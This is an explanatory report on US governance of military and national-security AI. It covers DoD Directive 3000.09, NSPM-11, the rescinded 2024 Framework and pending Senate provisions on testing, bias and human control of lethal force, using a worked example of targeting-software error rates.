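# Governance requirements for AI in national security: bias testing, operational testing, human oversight of lethal decisions, and accountability

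## What the four requirements are and which rules contain them

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise people and objects in imagery, propose targets, advise commanders and steer weapons. Governments and legislatures attach conditions to these uses, and most of the public debate is about four of them: testing for bias, testing under realistic conditions, human judgment over lethal force, and accountability for the outcome. The United States has published its rules more fully than other states, so most of the detail here comes from its Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

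Suppose a drone is filming a road. Image-recognition software at a ground station draws a box around a pickup truck and labels it a probable military vehicle. An analyst watches the video and agrees. A commander checks the case against the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot) and approves a strike. An aircraft releases a missile, whose seeker follows the truck until impact.

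Bias here means a systematic difference in a system's errors or recommendations between groups, places or countries. The software might label farmers' trucks as military more often in one province than in another, perhaps because few of its training images came from there. In operational testing, real users try the system in conditions close to those of its intended use, which here include dust, bad light, time pressure and enemy decoys. The requirement of human judgment concerns what the analyst and the commander know about the software, how long they have to decide, and whether they could realistically say no. Accountability concerns who is responsible for a mistake, such as targeting a truck that was carrying a family. The analyst, the commander, the officials who bought the software and the company that built it could all have contributed.

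### Counting the errors

Arguments about such systems often depend on error rates, and the same performance can look good by one rate and bad by another. Suppose the camera passes over 1,000 objects, 100 of which are military targets. The software flags 120 objects, of which 90 are targets, so it misses 10 targets. It also flags 30 of the 900 objects that are not targets, a false positive rate of 3.3%. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are targets, is 90 in 120, or 75%.

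The system's 30 false positives make up one in four of the flagged vehicles that a commander works through. The false positive rate is only 3.3% because it measures those mistakes as a share of all the vehicles that should not have been flagged, so it can make errors seem rarer than the commander will find them.

Precision also depends on how common targets are, so a precision figure from one theatre of war is a poor guide to another. Suppose the software is used in a district where only 10 objects in 1,000 are targets, and its error rates stay the same as before. It finds 9 of the 10 targets and wrongly flags 3.3% of the other 990 objects, which is 33. Now 33 of its 42 flags are wrong, and precision has dropped to 21%.

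### The law that already applies

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, governs the strike on the truck regardless of what software contributed to it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, is the standard statement of its rules. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts its core principles as binding customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. A false positive that nobody catches can lead to a strike on a person or object that this rule protects. Not every such strike is a violation, because its legality depends on what the attackers reasonably believed given the information they had. The quality of that information and the effort made to check it are therefore legally important.

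Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A computer can estimate how many people are standing near a truck. Whether that number is excessive depends on the military value of destroying the truck at that moment, and the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

The rule on precautions in attack applies most directly to analysts' work. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target proves not to be military. Article 36 of the protocol applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, and requires the state to determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. DoD conducts legal reviews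 of this kind under its own policies.

None of these rules mentions AI. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but puts no explicit limit on where AI may enter the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Such limits come from policy, which starts by sorting systems into types.

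### Decision support, semi-autonomous and autonomous systems

The software that flags the truck is a decision-support system, which means it makes recommendations and a person decides. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a digital map display and control platform. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), the US military already uses Maven in all its combatant commands, the headquarters that run its operations.

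The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides the definitions for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The missile in the example is semi-autonomous. Such a weapon may track and rank targets, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as the operator decides what to engage. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. If the drone searched the road alone and fired at whatever its software classed as a military truck, it would be autonomous. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can watch and stop but which fire without waiting for approval.

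Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses several real weapons that fit these categories less neatly. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, so the category is older than the current debate. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. In practice, then, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon because of a choice about design and procedure that its owner could change.

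The boundary also depends on how broadly an operator may "select" targets. The directive's glossary gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group and excludes a general class, such as a particular model of tank. A weapon ordered to destroy any tank of a given model is therefore not semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive's text is unclear on whether the original selection allows the swarm to hunt for them one by one.

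Decision support raises a bigger problem of scope. The directive does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems", but it lists cueing and prioritising targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. The same function may therefore be covered when it is part of a weapon but not when it runs on a headquarters screen, even if the person who fires relies on it just as heavily. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

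| Type | Who selects the target | Example | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A person, with a machine's recommendation | Maven Smart System | Unclear; not if the software falls outside "weapon system" | No, if it is not a weapon system |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | Altius, as its maker describes its use | Yes | No |
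| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | A ship's gun in automatic mode against incoming missiles | Yes | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against objects |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon | Harpy, arguably | Yes | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

### Directive 3000.09

The directive's central sentence requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.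 The briefing explains that human judgment here means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, concludes that only enemy radars are transmitting there and launches a radar-hunting drone could satisfy the standard without seeing the radar that the drone destroys.

The directive sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, and it does not require a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who approves each target. It is therefore wrong to describe the policy as a ban or as a human-in-the-loop requirement, though both descriptions are common. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a DoD official told the news outlet NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not contain the phrase,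 and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can operate without such a person. No public record shows that DoD has fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, but the directive allows officials to approve one.

The text is much more specific about testing. A weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational tests, whichever purchasing route it takes. These must give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. It must also finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Software changes after the first operational tests require further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work, and the service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in its design or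 surroundings that call for more tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees operational tests independently of the programmes, supervises the testing standards.

However, the directive sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum precision. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. That clarification is sensible, because a weapon that never fires has no false positives. But the officials who judge each system decide what level is acceptable, and outsiders seldom learn what level they chose.

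The directive devotes far less space to bias and accountability. It covers them mainly by incorporating five ethical principles for AI that DoD adopted in February 2020. The "Equitable" principle commits DoD to taking "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". Under the "Responsible" principle, DoD personnel are to exercise appropriate judgment and care while remaining responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. A separate clause requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to follow the law of war. The directive does not define a measure of bias, list groups or places to compare, or provide a procedure for determining fault after a wrongful strike. Other military rules cover investigation and punishment, but they do not turn the commitment on bias into a test that a system could fail.

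#### Senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first review, they check plans, for instance that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that a preliminary legal review exists. In the second, they need evidence: a completed legal review, tests under realistic conditions, proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly, and a monitoring regime. If the algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, an approved weapon may have to repeat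 the whole process. A move to a district with far fewer targets, as in the worked example, might count as such a change.

Four kinds of system skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects and not people;
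- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against objects only;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

The exemptions are understandable because an incoming missile leaves no time for committee review or even an operator's approval, and mistakes about objects usually do less harm than mistakes about people. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on testing, human judgment and legal review. The semi-autonomous exemption is the broadest because it depends on how DoD intends to use a weapon, not on what the weapon could do. Commanders need specific approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use.

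The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required DoD to notify it of any waiver, notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, and report to those committees each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These duties do not require DoD to inform the public. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that DoD has disclosed little about how it has applied the review to specific weapons.

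### From 2012 to the missing revision

DoD issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and the current one in January 2023. The 2023 version added the ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to support the reviewers, but Breaking Defense, a trade publication, found no major new limits in it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, agreed that little had changed and called it inadequate. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum, NSM-25, whose accompanying framework set rules for national security AI well beyond weapons. President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NSPM-11 also gave DoD 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that.

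The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. In early December, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. Public sources do not show whether DoD missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, because DoD need not publish the notice it owes the defence committees, and NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex. The content of any revision is also unknown. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how the update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and by systems that recommend targets. His letter (Gallego, 2026) requested answers by 26 June, but no public reply is known.

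DoD approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites Bloomberg's account of internal documents. DoD is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for initial operations. The milestones it reports cover careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not a new directive.

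### Four views of what should happen next

The Trump administration holds that commanders already answer for what their forces do, and that further procedure mostly keeps them from getting useful tools. Others want binding minimum requirements in policy and statute. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, for example, urges Congress to write them into the annual defence bill. Many countries and campaign groups would go further and require a human decision before lethal force, usually called "meaningful human control". Some companies that supply AI models also set their own limits. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that DoD took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons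 and domestic mass surveillance.

Part of this dispute is about who has the right to decide, which no experiment will resolve, but much of the rest is about facts. The existing chain of command is a stronger safeguard than its critics allow if analysts and commanders reliably catch the software's mistakes. If they mostly approve what the screen shows them, a law requiring their approval will protect fewer people than its supporters hope. The case for independent testing depends on how well results from a test range predict performance in war, and the case for bias testing depends on whether anyone can measure the relevant differences before a system is in use. The four camps also disagree about whether an investigator could trace a wrongful strike to a person who had the knowledge and time to prevent it.

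## The case for fast adoption under the existing chain of command

The Trump administration's case for moving quickly starts with the harm done by waiting. While officials review a new tool, soldiers do without it, analysts keep making the mistakes they make now, and an opponent who does not wait gets ahead. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that sets current policy, the White House complains that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

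In the truck example, the software missed 10 of 100 targets and wrongly flagged 30 other objects. An update that halved both errors would reduce the false flags to 15 and raise precision from 75% to 86%. For every month the update spends in review, commanders work with the worse version, and people whom the better version would have cleared stay at risk. Adversaries also change their decoys and jamming, so results from a test 18 months ago may no longer apply.

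Supporters add that AI can spare civilians, and NSPM-11 presents "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" as one of its benefits. Better sensing could, for instance, show a commander that a family has just climbed into a targeted truck, in time to call off the strike. This is plausible, but the memorandum offers no evidence for it, and accurate aim does not help if the target is wrong. According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An advocate of fast adoption could fairly reply that old data is a reason to modernise.

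The administration also argues that the law already binds everyone involved. A DoD official told NOTUS that "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software, must answer for whether a use of AI is lawful. A commander who approves a bad strike answers for it whether the tip came from software, an informant or a junior officer. On this view, a separate approval for the software causes delay without imposing any new duty. Rules written for current technology may also suit the next generation poorly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy could be outdated in six months.

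Commanders have reasons of their own to reject weapons that do not work. Michael Horowitz, the Biden administration official whose job in 2022 was to update Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS that another rewrite did not worry him much because he trusts the military to put reliability first. The incentive to reject unreliable weapons is probably strongest for failures that hurt the force itself, such as a missile that misses or hits friendly troops. It is weaker for a false positive that kills strangers, since the unit responsible may never learn of the mistake.

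Defence against drones is the easiest case for speed. On 5 November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Officials who refuse a request usually leave no record of the consequences, and this order creates one. It does not abolish legal review. But it covers only counter-drone weapons, where the threat may already be overhead and the target is a machine. Directive 3000.09 already exempts many such defences from senior review. The argument for speed is harder to extend to software that picks out vehicles with people in them.

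Haste can also reduce military advantage. In a June 2026 letter, Gallego warned that adversaries might trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. An accident could benefit them by leading a host country to restrict American bases or overflights.

### Hegseth's instructions of January 2026

Hegseth had already ordered faster adoption of AI in a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. It was one of three issued that day on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors. Hegseth told the whole department to become an "AI-first" force, arguing that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". He judged the danger of moving too slowly greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

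In AI research, alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word or give evidence for the comparison. His sentence covers both software that drafts emails and software that nominates targets, though the balance surely differs between them.

The orders themselves are concrete:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange for vendors' newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
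- The same office must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use the tools and what effect the tools have on missions. Future funding depends mainly on the figures for use and effect.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that are not in statute.
- Anyone who denies the office data must justify the denial within seven days.
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a budget review.

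Hegseth gave seven "pace-setting projects" six months to reach a first demonstration by their intended users. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways to fight with and against AI. GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The other three projects cover simulation, deterrence and office work.

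Hegseth's list of areas with "blockers" to eliminate includes "test and evaluation and certification". The memorandum makes no exception for the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09, which are department policy, but neither document makes clear whether the board could waive them for a weapon.

Skipping a test speeds up bad updates as well as good ones. Suppose the new software in the truck example raises 60 false flags in an unfamiliar province while still finding 90 targets. Its precision there would be 60%, worse than that of the version it replaced. Without a test, commanders would have to discover this from wrongful strikes. The harm caused by delay is therefore a much better reason to test faster than to test less.

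Instead of long testing, Hegseth calls for continuous experimentation in the field, with feedback "within days not years" and updates that outpace the enemy. That should work well where users see the result at once, as when a drone loses its signal. It works less well for false positives, because a crew that destroys a truck from the air may never find out who was inside. The memorandum does not require error rates to be measured, although the metric for mission impact could include them.

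### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and its design shows that he expects autonomy to play a large role. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026), and each armed service would create a component command for it (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

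Combatant commands normally fight with equipment that the services buy for them. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command, by contrast, is to have "service-like authorities", along with a four-star commander. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is to connect frontline operators directly with entrepreneurs and move spending decisions closer to combat units. Hegseth drew the idea from Ukraine, which he believes shows the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt".

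The plan needs legislation. In a memo of 30 November, the project's leaders set a deadline of 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's powers. If Congress passes no law, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent. Bringing buyers and users together should shorten the time it takes to fix failures in combat. It could also place the people who judge whether a drone is ready under a commander who wants it immediately, which would make outside testing more important.

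### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump's memorandum applies the same approach beyond DoD, to the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give staff the most advanced models without delay. Under "adaptation", they must use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and may customise or build their own where security or the mission requires it. Under "assurance", AI must be tested and have four technical qualities, and suppliers may not keep the power to disable or secretly change a system in use. Under "accountability", agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed "ideological bias" or carry out unlawful surveillance.

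The White House defined the four qualities in general terms:

| Quality | Meaning in NSPM-11 | What it could mean for the truck software |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system does what it should, without failing, in given conditions | Error rates hold steady on the kinds of road that testers used |
| Robustness | Performance holds up in varied circumstances, even outside the intended ones | Error rates do not jump in a new province or a dust storm |
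| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour towards set objectives | Engineers can make it more cautious near villages |
| Controllability | People can monitor the system and its results, and correct it as needed | An officer notices false flags rising and withdraws it |

Robustness is a demanding standard, since many systems do worse outside the conditions they were built for. But the memorandum sets no numerical threshold for any of the four, so officials decide how much is enough. Controllability is a weaker standard than it might seem, because a system could arguably meet the definition if its operators find and fix a fault after a wrongful strike. The memorandum uses the phrase "human oversight" only in the complaint about competitors, and the rules on human judgment in the use of weapons remain in Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response"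 but doesn't use the term elsewhere in the public text.

The memorandum's rule on responsibility is narrow. Commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations", which in context are the limits on censorship, ideological bias and surveillance and the duty to respect civil liberties. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised this as making commanders "personally accountable", but the memorandum does not contain the word "personally". It also does not set out how to investigate a wrongful strike abroad, so responsibility for one would still have to be established under the law of war and military discipline.

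The ban on ideological bias does not fill the gap on bias testing. NSPM-11 does not define the term, but Hegseth's January memorandum suggests what the administration means by it. Under a heading about clarifying "Responsible AI", he rejected models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. Such a benchmark might detect a chatbot's political slant, but it would not show that image software mislabels farmers' trucks more often in one province, or that a face-matching system makes more mistakes with women.

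NSPM-11 sets no test for demographic bias of that kind. An official could treat such bias as a failure of robustness, but NSPM-11 does not require this. The 2023 directive still contains the commitment to minimise unintended bias, but Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his own memorandum.

### The civil liberties criticism and the administration's answer

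The strongest complaint from civil liberties groups is that NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 Framework, which banned some uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 "provides no such framework", according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. EPIC also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although many noncitizens in the United States have the same protections.

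The objection to the wording is fair, but the wording probably has little legal effect. A presidential memorandum cannot cancel constitutional rights, and this one requires agencies to follow existing law. The practical danger is that an agency checks a system's effects on citizens and overlooks everyone else.

The White House's *Fact Sheet*, which accompanied the memorandum, calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable" and promises no unlawful surveillance of "the American people", a broader phrase than "citizens". It describes the 2024 rules as outdated and full of "ideological mandates" that burdened adoption. However, neither the fact sheet nor the memorandum names a useful tool that those rules delayed. The claim that extra approvals add delay without improving safety may be true, but these documents do not demonstrate it.

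Other reactions were more favorable. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the updating of military AI policy on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the former officials Nguyen and Horowitz gave a mixed assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

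Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, read the memorandum as "neither deregulation nor acceleration". That description is generous, since the policy section opens with a promise to accelerate. His stronger point was that the Biden administration relied on voluntary tests of frontier models through a civilian standards body, while NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of contracts. Whether this is stricter depends on the agencies' ability to verify the results. Nguyen urged Congress to fund independent evaluation and write the main safeguards into law.

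Horowitz served in the administration whose rules the policy replaced, but he still found "more continuity than change" in it. He approved of keeping humans accountable. But he said a system that relies on the chain of command works only if the people at the top accept checks on their own power, and he questioned whether this White House could be trusted to do so.

AI may also change the chain of command. In the National Defense University article *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano argue that the rapid spread of commercial language models through DoD signifies "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority". In the truck example, the commander keeps the same formal powers, but the software has already reduced 1,000 objects to 120, and the commander may never hear about the rest.

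### Which of the promised documents have appeared

NSPM-11 set deadlines for detailed rules to implement its principles. The most important of these rules for the civil liberties criticism is a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate".

| Document or task | Due in 2026 | Public status in early December |
|---|---|---|
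| Update to Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | No public copy found |
| Governance policy for national security systems | 3 September | No public copy found |
| Classified annex | 3 September | Secret by design |
| Roadmap for computing resources, including an AI test range | 3 September | Not established |
| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October | Not established; officials review it before publication |
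| Standard methods for testing and evaluation | 3 October | Not established; officials review them before any publication |
| Faster procurement, data exchanges, security partnerships, a training curriculum and a reserve of outside experts | 3 October | Not established |

Agencies may have finished some of this work without publishing it. The governance policy may also have started late, since Trump re-established one of the two bodies responsible for it, the Committee on National Security Systems, only in June (Edwards, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026).

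The missing governance policy leaves a bigger gap than the missing weapons directive, because the 2023 directive applies until DoD replaces it, while NSPM-11 repealed the 2024 Framework immediately. Six months later, outsiders still cannot compare the safeguards the administration removed with any replacements.

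## The case for binding minimum requirements in policy and statute

Most supporters of binding requirements want the military to use AI widely, but they disagree with the administration about whether a programme may skip checks. They think a system that influences lethal decisions should pass realistic tests and get approval from a named senior official before it is fielded. It should also keep records and have trained operators who can stop it. They would apply these requirements however urgently a system's sponsors want it in the field.

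Advocates of statutory requirements argue that policy cannot guarantee minimum requirements, because the officials it binds can rewrite it. The repeal of the 2024 Framework shows how easily officials can undo such a policy. Nobody could have sued to keep the Framework, because by its own terms it created no right that a court could enforce. Directive 3000.09 is equally vulnerable because DoD can reissue it at any time.

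Supporters also object that the directive leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined. A commander who studies a pickup truck for ten minutes and another who approves 40 flagged vehicles in an hour could both claim to have met the requirement.

Failures can kill friendly forces as well as civilians. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Gallego raised the same danger in a June 2026 question about friendly fire. This argument can appeal to legislators who otherwise distrust regulation.

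### The 2024 Framework

The fullest published model of such requirements is the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applied to DoD, the intelligence agencies and other departments, such as State and Homeland Security, when they used AI in national security systems, which are computer systems for intelligence, military command or similar work. It left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to DoD Directive 3000.09, so it mattered most for the software used alongside those weapons.

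The Framework banned nine kinds of use. Some of the bans added little, because they covered conduct that was already illegal, such as using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech. Others set new limits by barring agencies from using AI to work out a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. Agencies also had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

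One ban applied directly to the pickup truck case. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to detect whether noncombatants were present, unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. The ban was in effect a condition. Supporters of binding rules typically want conditions like this, which let commanders use a tool only after someone has shown that it works.

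The Framework allowed "high-impact" uses with extra safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, safety or several other interests. The Framework presumed that certain activities met this definition, including tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about their liberty or safety. It did not list software that flags vehicles. DoD would have had to decide whether the general definition covered such software, and an official could have argued that the analyst's own view of the video was the principal basis for the strike.

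#### The minimum practices

Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to complete a set of minimum practices. Applied to the truck software, they would have worked roughly like this:

- Officials write down the software's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and show that it suits the task better than the alternatives, such as more analysts. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks, they do not use it.
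- They check whether the training images cover the range of roads, vehicles and weather that the software will meet. If the vendor will not share the data, they get a description of it.
- They test the software in a realistic context. Where practicable, reviewers who took no part in developing it also evaluate it for the planned deployment.
- They look for significant differences in accuracy, precision or reliability between demographic groups, where this applies, and reduce causes of harmful bias.
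- They train and assess the analysts, covering the software's limits and expected failures, and take steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.
- They establish who is accountable for decisions based on the flags, keep monitoring the software in use, and protect staff who report unsafe behaviour.

On bias, the Framework was much more specific than Directive 3000.09, because it named the measures and the kind of groups to compare. But an official could have argued that it covered only demographic groups, not differences between places, such as precision of 75% in one province and 60% in another.

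Government employees received more protection than people abroad. An employee who lost a promotion because of an AI-informed decision was entitled to notice and, where practicable, a chance to have a human reconsider it. The minimum practices offered no such appeal to a person whom an agency wrongly labeled a terrorist.

#### Waivers and inventories

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system for up to a year, and could then renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate the decision, and had three days to report it to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser.

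The waiver process is a sensible way to handle urgent cases, since it allows speed but records which senior person accepted the risk. The weakness was that most of the evidence stayed inside the executive branch. DoD and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers each year, but not what they covered. Agencies' annual inventories of high-impact uses went to the national security adviser, who works for the president.

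There is little public evidence of how well the Framework worked. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to adopt the minimum practices. By then an administration that disliked such rules had been in office for three months. The Framework shows that officials can write detailed requirements for secret systems, but it did not last long enough to show whether those requirements prevent mistakes or mainly delay useful tools.

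### Reporting duties in the fiscal 2026 act

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, requires DoD to notify Congress when it waives the senior review in Directive 3000.09. The act also orders DoD to form a team to assess the AI models DoD uses and write a common framework for judging them, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use.

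Under these duties, DoD must inform Congress of a risk but need not limit it. It can grant an unwise waiver and still comply by giving notice. DoD could also remove the senior review from its directive, and then it would not need a waiver. Supporters of binding rules therefore want a statute to require the review itself.

### The Senate committee's text of June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved such a text on 10 June 2026 as part of its bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, most of it came from a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee meant to regulate autonomous weapons rather than prevent them. Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would make it permanent policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial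 intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported. Section 1647 defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the context in which a weapon operates, to supervise and stop it, and to ensure that its use is lawful. To make this possible, a covered system would have to:

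- allow operators to supervise it during a mission;
- allow commanders or operators to intervene in its use of force, or end it, at every stage;
- include a fail-safe that gives people manual control if an enemy jams or deceives the system;
- give operators enough information about its status and decision logic to understand and control it;
- keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions for later review.

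All five requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three only "when appropriate given system design". If engineers built a drone with no radio link to prevent jamming, nobody could recall it, and the manufacturer could argue that a means of intervention was not appropriate for that design. Another clause, which lacks the same qualification, requires a way to deactivate any deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, so DoD's lawyers would have to reconcile the two.

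#### Human judgment and the scope of the text

The committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by sorting weapons into two levels. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 covers those whose failure would pose a moderate or high risk. The definition does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise over weapons at either level.

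The committee used a different test for AI software, which belongs in Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect DoD's ability to carry out the mission. The test leaves out danger to civilians, a strange omission for software that nominates targets. The classification matters because only Level 2 systems must meet the testing requirements in full.

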